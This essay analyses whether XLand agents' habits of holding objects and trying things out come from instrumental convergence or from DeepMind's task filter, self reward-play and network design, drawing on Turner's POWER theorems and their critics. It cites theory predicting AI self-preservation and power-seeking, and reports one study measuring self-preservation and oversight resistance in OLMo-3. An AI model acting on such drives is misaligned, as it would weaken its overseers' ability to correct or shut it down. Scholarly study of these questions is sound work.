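# Why trained agents hold objects and try things out: useful means or the statistics of their training tasks

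## The case that useful means recur across tasks

DeepMind trained software agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates hundreds of thousands of games, each with a new goal for the agent. Whatever the goal, the agents moved objects around and kept trying new arrangements until they received a reward. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes such behaviours as "widely applicable to many tasks rather than specialised to an individual task".

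If one agent has to get a yellow sphere onto a red floor and another has to get the same sphere next to a purple cube, both will probably start by picking up the sphere. An agent with no better plan can also keep rearranging whatever is within reach, which works for many goals too. Doing this well takes some skill, because the agent has to choose objects that matter and stop as soon as the right state appears, but the skill isn't specific to any one goal. The agent therefore acquires a set of general methods because they work. The strongest version of the claim is that a designer need not reward holding objects, or even think of it, because any rich enough set of goals in a world of movable things would produce the habit.

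This kind of argument predates XLand. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as the most prominent advocates of the idea, called instrumental convergence. Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success under a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples of these convergent means are self-preservation, keeping one's goals as they are, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bostrom was concerned with superintelligent machines and did not list lifting cubes, but his inference carries over to agents in a world of coloured blocks. If a behaviour is useful for most goals, we should expect to see it whatever the goal.

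### POWER and the counting theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes a version of that inference. It uses the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward $R(s)$ for being in state $s$. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. Near 0, only the next state matters, and near 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues vary the reward and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

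They define the POWER of a state as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted total reward from $s$ onwards under an optimal policy. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps POWER finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER measures how well an agent could do from $s$, averaged over the goals it might have.

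If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a dead end, where the agent stays forever, has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle either where it is or in one neighbouring state has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the neighbour but must come straight back, POWER is between these values, at about 0.58 for a very patient agent.

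The theorem does not need the uniform distribution. It starts from any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the agent must choose between two branches, and the right branch contains a relabelled copy of everything on the left, plus something more. For any assignment of rewards that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies makes right the better choice. Two different left-favouring assignments never turn into the same right-favouring one, so the left-favouring ones cannot be in the majority. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most permutations of the reward, optimal policies lead to states where more outcomes remain open, and that those states also tend to have more POWER.

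"Most" here only means that at least as many reward functions favor the tendency as oppose it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the guarantee to at least three quarters for a small example, and they found that the tendency gets stronger as the environment contains more such symmetries. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

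### Two doors

A building has two doors. One leads to outcome A, and the other leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. The agent can't go back through either door, each outcome lasts forever, and the agent is patient enough that the extra step at the junction hardly matters to it.

There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes. A comes top in 6 of them, and one of B, C and D comes top in the other 18. So if the best outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, three quarters of goals favour the second door. With uniform rewards the junction also has POWER 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, against 1/2 for A. (The two three-quarters are no accident. If the best of B, C and D is worth $m$, a uniform draw for A falls below it with probability $m$, so the share of goals that favour the second door is just the average of $m$.)

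Patience matters a good deal because an agent that cares only about the next state doesn't value the later options a junction provides. If rewards are identically distributed across states, each door is equally likely to look better to such an agent.

Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most the range of the rewards times $1-\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that picks up a cube can usually put it down again, so holding the cube and not holding it have nearly the same POWER. POWER matters more when an action is irreversible. It would give an agent a reason not to push the only useful cube out of reach, but much less reason to pick the cube up.

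A state can have high POWER without being on the way to most goals, because POWER is a mean and a few goals with very large payoffs can pull it up. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Anyone who wants to explain holding objects by its usefulness therefore needs theory beyond POWER.

### Why a learner would store a shared step

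Research on subgoal discovery is about how a learner could find, without help, the intermediate states worth aiming for. The standard example is two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in one room, and its goal is somewhere in the other. The goal's location changes from task to task, but every successful route goes through the doorway. Researchers call such a state a bottleneck.

McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for bottlenecks in the agent's own history. A state that recurs in successful runs and is missing from failed ones is a candidate subgoal, and the agent learns a separate, reusable routine for reaching it. Menache and colleagues (2002) did something similar, which Turner and colleagues cite as an example of an agent finding convergently instrumental states and steering towards them.

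An agent that reuses what it has learned needs less practice on later tasks. Suppose it takes 1,000 practice runs to learn the way to the doorway and another 1,000 to learn the way from there to any one goal. Learning twenty goals from scratch takes 40,000 runs, but only 21,000 if the agent stores the first leg and reuses it. If only two of the twenty goals lie beyond the door, storing the first leg saves at most 1,000 runs, and in the other eighteen tasks it gives the agent one more thing to try that doesn't help.

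Solway and co-authors (2014) define the best way to divide behaviour into reusable parts as the one that makes learning easiest across the set of tasks the agent will face. By this definition, a doorway is worthless as a subgoal if no task requires going through it, even if it is the narrowest place on the map.

Lifting an object has the same structure. Most routes from "the sphere is here" to "the sphere is over there" pass through a state in which the agent is holding the sphere, and every goal that needs the sphere somewhere else shares that state. A neural network trained on all these tasks does not have to search explicitly for bottlenecks, because each task that needs a lifted object adjusts the same weights in roughly the same direction. DeepMind's agents also had an attention mechanism that used estimates of the subgoals in the current game, which may have made it easier to share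 the lifting routine across tasks. This explanation seems to me not to depend on POWER, and it is the better of the two for a reversible act like holding.

### Gallow's objection and the replies to it

All of this assumes a distribution over goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from the usual assumption that we know nothing about the goals, and models it as a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome has a score for how much the agent desires it. Every outcome has the same expected score, scores are distributed symmetrically around that average, and learning one score gives no information about the others. Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, however complex, such an agent is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. He finds that most of the means on Bostrom's list are not favoured under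 these assumptions.

The two doors pass it. There are four complete plans, one for each outcome, and any two of them are equally likely to beat each other; but three of the four begin at the second door. Gallow has a close relative of this example, in which a different prize comes up each day and the agent either takes it, which ends the game, or waits. On the first day it will very probably wait. So he accepts a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, one towards keeping one's present desires. (Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the last of these in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. It hardly matters in XLand, where the goal comes from outside.)

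He denies that a bias towards further choices amounts to a drive for survival or resources. If a safe choice ends the game, but survivors of a round of Russian roulette face the same decision again, the bias favours playing roulette despite the risk of death.

Gallow also pulls apart the two halves of Bostrom's thesis. Being a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become one, because the attempt would cost them more than the money is worth to them. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources first. The same goes for an XLand agent whose goal is to be near a purple cube and which is already walking towards it. Usefulness in general does not pay for the time a step takes now. (Sharadin presses a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*: such arguments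 need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. XLand supplies one by construction, since promoting a goal there means earning more reward.)

Gallow mentions the most damaging consideration for the useful-means view, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. An agent trained for a particular task is more likely to end up wanting that task than any of the countless other things it might have wanted. A random draw models ignorance about goals, but we don't have to be ignorant about the goals in XLand, because a program generated them and anyone with its output can count them.

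Tarsney partly defends results like Turner's against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He describes each position an agent might reach in terms of the lotteries available from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to every outcome. In the simplest case, one position confers more power than another because it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, as it might when the agent gains some all-purpose resource, the agent will almost surely choose the position that offers it. If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller, as with the two doors, the general guarantee is that the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with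 the larger set as the one with the smaller.

### When some goals are commoner than others

If the task generator instead makes A the best outcome in 60 per cent of tasks, only 40 per cent favour the second door, though the building hasn't changed. In general, if A is best $w$ times as often as each of the $k$ outcomes behind the second door, the share of tasks that favour that door is $k/(k+w)$.

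| How often A is best, relative to each other outcome | Second door favoured, 3 outcomes behind it | Second door favoured, 9 outcomes behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 75% | 90% |
| Twice as often | 60% | 82% |
| Three times | 50% | 75% |
| 4.5 times | 40% | 67% |

The symmetry argument therefore survives a modest skew in the goals. If the second door leads to three outcomes, the generator must pick A more than three times as often as each of them before most goals favour the first door. If it leads to nine, the generator must pick A more than nine times as often. But a program that samples and filters goals can easily produce a skew large enough to overturn the conclusion, even if nobody intends it.

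A defender of useful means can accept the 40 per cent figure. Where A is usually best, the first door is the useful means, so an agent that takes it is still choosing a means to its ends. This reply seems right, but it makes usefulness depend on the tasks the generator happens to set. It therefore gives up the strongest version of the view, on which any rich set of goals would produce the same habits.

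Some results hold however skewed the distribution of goals is. Suppose the junction also has a passage to A. The second door then gives access to everything the first one does, so no distribution of goals can make the first door better, apart from the time lost. Tarsney's first two results are like this, because his proofs compare what an agent with a given goal can get from each position and don't rely on symmetry between goals. An XLand agent that picks up a cube it can put down again is in nearly the same situation. But this guarantees only that the agent will do no worse. If the goal has nothing to do with the cube, holding it takes time and gains nothing, and the argument gives no reason to expect the agent to do it.

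Another of Tarsney's proofs shows that it is also not enough for the generator to treat all outcomes alike. The proof can be applied to an agent that faces outcomes A, B, C and D and must choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with anything except one outcome should take the first power, which satisfies it for certain, while the second would do so five times in six. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a one-half chance of getting that outcome instead of one third. Both kinds of agent can come from distributions that treat the four outcomes evenly. Tarsney concludes that predicting a choice can require substantive information about the process that generates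 an agent's goals.

How many goals favour an option also depends on what counts as one outcome. Turner and colleagues get their result about shutdown by representing shutdown as a single dead-end state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. By the same theorem, most permutations of the reward now favour Dreamland over the ordinary rooms. Similarly, in the two-door example, if A comes in five colours, the first door has five outcomes and the second has three, so five eighths of the goals favour the first. In XLand, a goal can only mention differences that its predicates can express (yes-or-no statements about the world, such as "I hold the yellow sphere"), so which differences matter is settled, but only by the designers' choice of predicates.

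### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable and learned policies in large environments are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise. XLand agents see their world through first-person images and learn by trial and error, so they fall outside the theorem on both counts.

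Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Its central idea, as in the paper with Tadepalli, is retargetability, which means roughly that changing one setting can redirect the same decision procedure towards any of the available outcomes. The procedure doesn't have to be optimal for this to hold. An XLand agent fits the description fairly well, since it is given a text description of its goal and the same network has to work for every goal.

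Thorstad's broadest objection is that permuting an agent's values tells us little about the agent, who acts on the values she actually has. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make this person a robber, but that does not show that she could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to her options increases the number of permutations in which she is a criminal, without making her any likelier to have become one. The theorem does not model learning, so it does not show how close an agent came to having other values.

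The theorem doesn't refer to any training process, but I think it fits XLand unusually well. The same agent faces one goal after another in XLand, so a count over goals describes something that happens during training, whereas for a lone superintelligence it describes only agents that might have existed. But XLand's task generator determines how much weight each goal gets, so the goals can no longer be assumed to have equal weight.

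Later theorems about trained agents have a similar gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions compatible with its training. He adds that a step that serves one of an agent's goals need not serve its goals as a whole, since it may hinder others. The first objection applies fully to an XLand agent, but the second mostly doesn't, because the agent has only one goal at a time.

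Learning also changes the behaviour an observer should expect. An optimal agent takes the second door when its best outcome is there, and never otherwise. An agent that reads its goal imperfectly does better, when unsure, to choose the door that has more often led to the best outcome. If A was best in 60 per cent of its training tasks, it will sometimes take the first door when the goal is C. This habit reflects how often each task appeared in training, not how useful the first door is for the current goal.

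Measurements on a trained language model support the same conclusion. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested the open model OLMo-3 at successive stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They looked for behaviour that Bostrom's argument predicts, such as self-preservation and resistance to oversight. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0 per cent before this training began, 46.1 per cent near step 200 and 11.8 per cent at the end. The general usefulness of staying in operation presumably did not rise and fall this much during training. However, this is one model family, and language models differ from XLand agents in almost every respect.

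## The case that the task generator and the reward explain the behaviour

An agent can learn a behaviour that helps with most goals for a narrower reason, such as that its training tasks often required the behaviour or once rewarded it directly. One way to tell is to separate what was new in the tests that XLand's agents passed from what they had already met millions of times.

The training tasks came from much the same procedure as the test tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind's technical paper on the project, explain that their program removed any training world that matched a test world, and any training game that matched a test game or differed from it only in the colours of the objects. The test tasks were new by that standard, but the physics, the controls and the gadgets for freezing and removing objects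 were the same everywhere. Each world held twelve objects, one for every combination of three colours and four shapes. Each episode lasted 900 steps, or two minutes, and each goal drew on a single list of 212 predicates, built from four relations: near, on, seeing and holding.

Hide and seek is a good example, because the paper places it far outside the training distribution. The seeker's goal consists of one predicate, "I see the opponent". Stooke and colleagues point out that the agents did train on games in which they had to see the other player, but in those games the other player had a different goal. Similarly, to win capture the flag, a player has to get two cubes onto its own floor, and statements about cubes on floors occur throughout the list. The agents had never met these combinations, but they were very familiar with the individual predicates.

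The agents also had a lot of practice. The team trained five generations of agents, one after another, and DeepMind reports that each agent in the last one trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, set in about 4,000 worlds. At 900 steps an episode, that is about 220 million episodes, or an average of about 65 per task.

The rival view is that XLand's agents lift and rearrange objects because their designers unintentionally set up training so that little else would be rewarded. Mistakes did little harm in these worlds. A filter discarded tasks that an agent could pass without doing anything in particular. The first two generations were rewarded for making their goals change from false to true and back, and the network had built-in parts for checking whether a change had worked. If this is right, there is very little left to explain by appeal to means that serve most goals.

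### Worlds in which mistakes don't last

The generator builds each world by filling a grid with ready-made tiles, such as ramps and floors of different heights, following rules about which tiles can be next to each other. It takes the largest connected stretch of exposed floor as the playable area and places objects only there. It can also adjust the world to the game, so that every player, object and floor named in the goals is present and exposed in that area. An agent in training could therefore rely on being able to reach whatever it needed.

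The route to a goal could be long, though. To get more interesting layouts, Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on the single goal of being near a yellow object while an evolutionary program altered the worlds around it. The program kept a new world if the agent scored at least once in 100 trial episodes but in fewer than half of them. The worlds it kept had long routes, forks, narrow paths and hidden objects. The team then used this collection as a base for both training and testing, so the need to search was built into the worlds before anyone chose a goal.

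An agent can drop from a high tile to a lower one, which the paper's maps of the worlds count as an ordinary move, and in training there was always a way back up. Mistakes with the gadgets are also temporary. An object that a player removes with the tagging gadget returns to its starting place after three seconds, and a frozen object comes loose after five.

The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. In some of these, the agent has to get near an object on the far side of a chasm, which requires building a ramp across. An agent that falls in can't get out. Stooke and colleagues report that their agents fell in. They note that training contained no such inescapable regions, and suggest that the agents behave as if they could not get trapped.

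This is a problem for the view that usefulness across goals is enough to produce a behaviour. Staying out of a hole with no exit helps with almost any goal, and the theorems about keeping options open are most relevant to irreversible choices. If usefulness were enough, the agents should have learned this habit whatever their training tasks. They didn't, and the obvious explanation is that no training task rewarded it.

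A defender of the useful-means view can answer that a learner only picks up a means it has experienced as useful. In the training worlds, stepping off a ledge was often the quickest way down, so the agents had learned what was useful there. That seems correct but, as with the two doors, it means that what is useful depends on what the generator supplies.

The chasm evidence is limited. There were two gap tasks, and the agents scored in the one with the smaller gap, though a score only means that the agent reached the object at least once. At the larger gap, the agents failed to build a ramp and also fell in. An agent that can't build a ramp gets no reward whether it jumps in or waits at the edge, so only the falling is evidence of how the agents treat traps.

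### The filter on tasks

Most tasks that a generator produces at random are useless for training, because the agent either can't do them at all or can do them already. XLand therefore used dynamic task generation. Before a proposed task $x$ entered training, the agent played it ten times, and so did a control policy that chose its actions uniformly at random. A return is the number of steps, out of 900, on which the goal was true. Write $R_\pi(x)$ for the agent's return, $R_{\text{cont}}(x)$ for the control policy's return and $V_{\text{cont}}(x)$ for its average. The task had to pass three tests:

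$$\Pr[R_\pi(x)>m_s]<m_{\text{solved}}$$

$$\Pr[R_\pi(x)>R_{\text{cont}}(x)+m_>]>m_{>\text{cont}}$$

$$V_{\text{cont}}(x)<m_{\text{cont}}$$

The top line rejects tasks that are too easy. In the paper's example, $m_s$ is 450 and $m_{\text{solved}}$ is 0.1, so the program rejects a task if the agent scores above 450 in even one of its ten episodes. The middle line rejects tasks that are too hard. With $m_>$ at 2 and $m_{>\text{cont}}$ at 0.9, the agent has to beat random action by more than 2 points in all ten episodes. The bottom line, with $m_{\text{cont}}$ at 5, rejects any task on which random action averages 5 points or more.

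Here is how some invented tasks, with invented scores, would fare under those thresholds.

| Task | Random action, average | Agent, ten episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hold the black cube | 880 | 850 to 900 | Rejected, random action scores |
| Have the yellow sphere near the purple cube, where it already is | 800 | 700 to 900 | Rejected, random action scores |
| Bring the yellow sphere to the purple cube from across the world | 0 | 60 to 310 | Accepted |
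| The same task after more training | 0 | 200 to 620 | Rejected, too easy |
| Get three objects onto three different floors | 0 | 0 in all ten | Rejected, too hard |

Five points out of 900 is just over half of one per cent of the episode. A goal that is true at the start normally stays true until something disturbs it, and random action will collect far more than five points before that happens. So almost every task that passes must begin with its goal false, and some agent must make a specific change that random action seldom makes.

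Carrying an object is a change of this kind. The agent's grab command is either on or off, so a uniformly random policy has it on half the time. If carrying requires the command to stay on, such a policy has about a one in a billion chance of holding an object for 30 steps, or four seconds. Tasks that require moving an object any distance will therefore pass this part of the filter, but so will a task that only requires the agent to walk up a ramp and find a hidden cube. The filter is a good explanation of why the agents act on the world instead of standing still, but a weaker explanation of why they do so by picking things up.

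The starting thresholds for the agent's scores were looser than those in the example. A task could enter if the agent beat random action by more than 7.5 points in one of its ten episodes, and it counted as too easy only if the agent scored above 375 in all ten. The starting threshold for random action was 0, and no return can be below 0, so a rule requiring a lower return can't have applied literally. Presumably the filter let through only tasks on which random action scored 0, which would make it stricter on this point than in the example.

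These numbers then changed during training. The team trained a population of agents side by side, each with its own thresholds, and from time to time replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a better one. The copy inherited the better agent's current training tasks, along with slightly altered thresholds. (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a later XLand agent whose training set also admits only tasks above a fitness threshold.)

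The requirement to beat random action also creates a feedback loop, which may be the best argument for the rival view. An agent practises only what it can already do a little. If it has a habit of moving objects, it will occasionally score on tasks that need an object moved, those tasks will enter its training set, and practice on them will strengthen the habit. An agent that only walked around and looked at things would fail the same tasks, so the filter would discard them and the agent would go on practising walking and looking. A small early difference in behaviour could therefore lead two agents with the same generator to train on quite different tasks.

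Stooke and colleagues tracked how the accepted tasks changed over the five generations, for one agent in each population. One measure, "initial atom changes", gradually rose. It counts the predicates that must change from their starting values to satisfy at least one of the goal's options, the alternative sets of predicates that would each make the goal true. From the third generation on, the agents also met stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. The easier tasks dropped out as the agents improved, although nobody had set the filter to prefer tasks with these features.

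That fits the rival view well, since a growing share of training required several changes to the world before the agent received any reward. But initial atom changes measure what a goal requires and don't show how an agent achieves it. For example, a goal that needs two changes may require the agent to stand on the white floor and look at its opponent, which involves no objects.

The final agent's results weakly support the same conclusion. Compared with older agents the team kept for evaluation, it did best on goals that needed many initial changes, and better on goals that relate two objects than on goals about the players themselves. The filter had been supplying more and more tasks that needed many changes. But the scores are relative, so they could also mean that the older agents were unusually bad at such games.

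### Reward for making the goal flip

In the first two generations the agents did not train on the ordinary reward. An ordinary XLand reward $r_t$ is 1 on every step when the goal is true and 0 otherwise. The early generations used self reward-play, in which the reward is

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t=|r_t-r_{t-1}|.$$

The reward is 1 whenever the goal has just become true or just become false, and 0 otherwise. The episode continues after each change, so an agent that has put the sphere next to the cube can earn its next point by moving the sphere away again. Stooke and colleagues compare this to a two-player game in which one player wants the goal true, the other wants it false, and the same agent plays both sides in turn.

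The two rewards favour very different conduct.

| What the agent does in 900 steps | Ordinary reward | Self reward-play |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still, with the goal true from the start | 900 | 0 |
| Makes the goal true after 100 steps, then stands still | 800 | 1 |
| Makes the goal true after 100 steps, then reverses it every 20 steps | 400 | 40 |

The table adds up undiscounted points, but in training the discount factor fell to zero at each change, so nothing after the next change counted. The agent therefore learned to bring about one change as soon as possible, then the next. With the paper's usual discount factor of 0.99 per step, a change 20 steps away is worth 0.82 of its undiscounted value, and a change 100 steps away only 0.37.

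The team had a practical reason for this. XLand's agents can't see their reward, so under the ordinary reward, an agent that disturbs things may turn a true goal false without noticing. This teaches it to leave things alone. Self reward-play removes that penalty and rewards interference.

For two generations, the agents earned their reward by changing the world until the goal flipped, which is very nearly what DeepMind later observed. This was a direct reward, meaning a reward for the behaviour itself rather than for what it leads to, so explaining why the agents later behaved this way whatever their goal doesn't require a theory of convergent means.

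Agents were rewarded for the flip, however, and the easiest way to produce one depended on the goal. If the goal was to see the yellow pyramid, an agent could keep earning points by turning its head. If the goal was to be near the purple cube, it could step forwards and back. Moving an object earned points in itself only when the goal concerned where that object was or whether someone was holding it. Self reward-play therefore explains a disposition to keep changing whatever the goal is about, but it explains the handling of objects only to the extent that goals in training were about objects.

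A second pressure came from how the team chose which agents to copy. In these two generations it used participation, the percentage of tasks in which an agent gets any reward, even for a single step out of 900. An agent that wanders until the goal happens to come true scores as well as one that heads straight for it, so the selection favoured anything that works occasionally on many tasks. The team compared agents in later generations on the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their scores, which still ranks an agent that does passably in nearly every game above one that excels at a minority and fails the rest. DeepMind is therefore partly describing its own selection rule when it calls the behaviours widely applicable.

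After two generations the best agent earned some reward in 91 per cent of the test tasks. The final agent, three generations later, did so in 95 per cent, and the rest were impossible even for a human player. So agents could already score in nearly all the possible tasks before any of them had trained on the ordinary reward. Later training mostly improved how well they did in those tasks. The team divides each score by the best that a set of trained agents can achieve. Between the second generation and the fifth, the 10th-percentile score rose from 23 to 82 per cent on this measure, and the median from 79 to 112 per cent. The agents seem to have first learned to stumble into rewarding states, and then to reach them sooner and stay there. This is an inference, because the percentages don't record how often either agent picked anything up.

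Each generation also learned from the one before by distillation, which means training a new network to imitate an older one. For its first 4 billion steps, every generation after the first paid a penalty for acting differently from the best agent of the previous generation. The penalty applied only on steps that followed an unrewarded one:

$$\ell_t=(1-r_{t-1})\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{teacher}}_t\,\|\,\pi_t\big).$$

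Here $r_{t-1}$ is the ordinary reward on the previous step, and KL is a standard measure of how far the new agent's action probabilities are from its teacher's. When the goal was true, the term was zero and the new agent was free to depart from its teacher. Stooke and colleagues wanted the teacher to help with exploration, not to be copied outright. The term therefore passed on what the older agent did while it was still looking for a way to get rewarded. In the third generation, that was the behaviour self reward-play had produced.

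DeepMind remarks that the agents' behaviours "often appear to be accidental", yet occur consistently. An agent that learned to lift and drop things when it was getting no reward could keep doing so out of habit, without any plan for the object. Its behaviour would look much like what DeepMind describes.

### A network that came with tests for success

The agents also had help with stopping at the right moment. An agent that can't see its reward has to work out from its current view whether its goal is true. DeepMind built a predictor into the network that uses the network's memory of the episode so far to estimate whether each predicate in the goal is currently true. The team trained the predictor on the correct answers from the simulator, as one would train any image classifier. Its estimates then pass into the part of the network that chooses actions.

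Training gave the agents the correct answers about whether they had succeeded, so open-ended play alone need not explain how they learned to recognise success. They still had to learn how to use this information, and no part of the network is built to make an agent keep trying until the predicates are true. But trial and error is much easier to learn with a reliable test of success.

Another module compares the options when a goal can be satisfied in several ways. It estimates how much reward the agent would collect by pursuing the whole goal, and by concentrating on each option until the end of the episode. If an option has a higher estimate than the whole goal, the module shifts the network towards the internal state that goes with that option. This design is based on a simple theorem that an optimal agent can do at least as well with a choice of options as with any one of them alone. If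 the estimate for one option is higher than the estimate for the whole goal, the latter must therefore be too low. Extra terms in training pushed the estimates towards agreement with the theorem, and in the finished agent they agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time.

The paper's abstract lists option switching among the "interesting emergent heuristic behaviours". The agent's designers built a module to make it drop one option when a better one comes into view. The agent still had to learn what each option is worth, because the module starts with no information about that. But the design explains option switching more plainly than it explains the other behaviours in the list, and it would be odd to count it as evidence that useful means arise by themselves.

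The network's design may also have encouraged the agents to share behaviour across goals. The recurrent core, which holds the agent's memory, processes images and touch without receiving the goal, which enters only afterwards. Stooke and colleagues tested what happens when the goal changes partway through an episode, which never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, the agents did almost exactly as well as agents whose memory had been wiped at the moment of the change. The team thinks the separation between memory and goal is arguably responsible. It is less surprising that an agent does much the same things whatever its goal when a large part of the network serves every goal.

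The network's built-in parts do more to explain why the agent stops and switches than why it picks things up. The agent receives a signal indicating whether it is holding something, how far away the object is and how much force it is applying. This presumably makes grabbing easier to learn, but nothing in the network rewards the agent for it.

### What happened when the team removed these aids

Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. In the early-training set, they trained agents from scratch and measured participation. Agents with both dynamic task generation and self reward-play reached 84 per cent participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly when the team removed the filter, the zero discount at each flip, or self reward-play as a whole. Agents with none of these aids learned no meaningful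 policy.

For later training, the team used a set-up like that of the third generation. The agents trained on the ordinary reward for 20 billion steps, after an initial period of distillation from an agent that had trained on self reward-play. The measure was the 10th-percentile score. Replacing the evolving population with eight separate agents cost the best agent about 20 per cent of its performance. Taking out the goal module as well cost about another 30 per cent. Removing only dynamic task generation, with everything else in place, cost about 65 per cent. (A last comparison kept the fourth generation running for longer, and the fifth still overtook it, so starting afresh from a good teacher helped too.)

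The early results count against the strongest version of the useful-means view. The agents without aids had a very rich set of goals (XLand's rules allow more than $10^{18}$, by the paper's lower bound), and lifting a sphere was as useful for those goals as ever. But the agents didn't learn to do it to any useful effect, because a learner can discover that an action is useful only if it sometimes leads to reward. With sparse reward and mostly unsuitable tasks, lifting a sphere hardly ever did. A much longer run might have gone differently, since 16 billion steps is a small part of the final agents' training.

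The ablations are weaker evidence for the rival view than they seem, because they measured scores and the dispute is about behaviours. A 65 per cent drop in the 10th-percentile score doesn't show how often the agents lifted or moved objects. An agent that has learned nothing won't carry cubes about, whichever explanation of cube-carrying is true. So the collapse shows that the filter and the early reward were needed for learning in general, which both sides can accept. To favour the rival view, an experiment would have to produce agents that score about equally well but handle objects more or less often depending on how they were trained.

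### The reply from the later generations

The agents that DeepMind described had not trained on self reward-play. From the third generation on, training used the ordinary reward, which rewarded agents when their goal was true and gave nothing for switching it between true and false. In the final generation, agents imitated the teacher for only 4 billion of roughly 200 billion steps, about 2 per cent. After that, an inherited habit had to be useful enough to persist without imitation.

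Ordinary reward also somewhat discouraged idle habits. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that spends 20 steps on a pointless detour loses about 18 per cent of its discounted reward. Training also removed at least one habit that the early generations had good reason to acquire. Self reward-play rewards an agent for undoing its own success, but DeepMind describes the final agents as stopping once they recognise the correct state. If training could remove that habit, it could also have removed the habit of picking things up and rearranging them. That habit probably survived because it kept earning reward. This reply rules out the crudest version of the rival view, that the behaviour is just a leftover from the first two generations.

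It doesn't rule out a more careful version. How strongly training discourages a habit depends on what the agent would otherwise be doing. A detour loses reward for an agent that knows how to reach the goal, but an agent that has no idea would have earned nothing anyway, so it loses nothing by shuffling objects around. A habit from the early generations could therefore last in exactly the situations where observers noticed it, when the agent seems not to know what to do.

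The later tasks were not an independent test of the habit either. A filter admitted a task only if the agent already did better on it than random action, and by then the agent had learned to imitate its teacher's way of searching. The filter therefore tended to exclude tasks on which the inherited behaviour didn't help, so the agent's earlier habits helped select the tasks on which the behaviour continued to succeed. A defender of the useful-means explanation can still argue that handling objects was useful on those tasks, and nothing in the training procedure contradicts that. But the later generations are not evidence that it would have been equally useful, or that the agents would have discovered its use, if the tasks had been selected differently.

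## Trying actions: when exploration pays

If an agent has some idea how to reach its goal, trying an unfamiliar action takes time it could have spent making progress. If trying things out is a means to almost any goal, its benefits should outweigh that lost time in a wide range of situations.

Suppose an agent has $T$ steps left and presses one of two buttons on each step. The safe button gives a reward of 0.5. The other button is good with probability $p$, in which case it gives 1 on every press. Otherwise it gives 0 on every press. The agent can find out which kind it is by pressing it once, and can then stay with the better of the two buttons.

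If the unknown button is bad, the agent has lost the 0.5 it would have earned on that step. If the button is good, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on all $T$ steps. On average, trying it once is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12\,pT-\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12\big[p(T+1)-1\big],$$

which is positive exactly when $p>1/(T+1)$. With nine steps left, the threshold is 10 per cent.

| Chance that the unknown button is good | Average gain from trying it, 4 steps left | 9 steps left | 19 steps left |
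|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.375 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 20% | 0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 50% | +0.75 | +2 | +4.5 |

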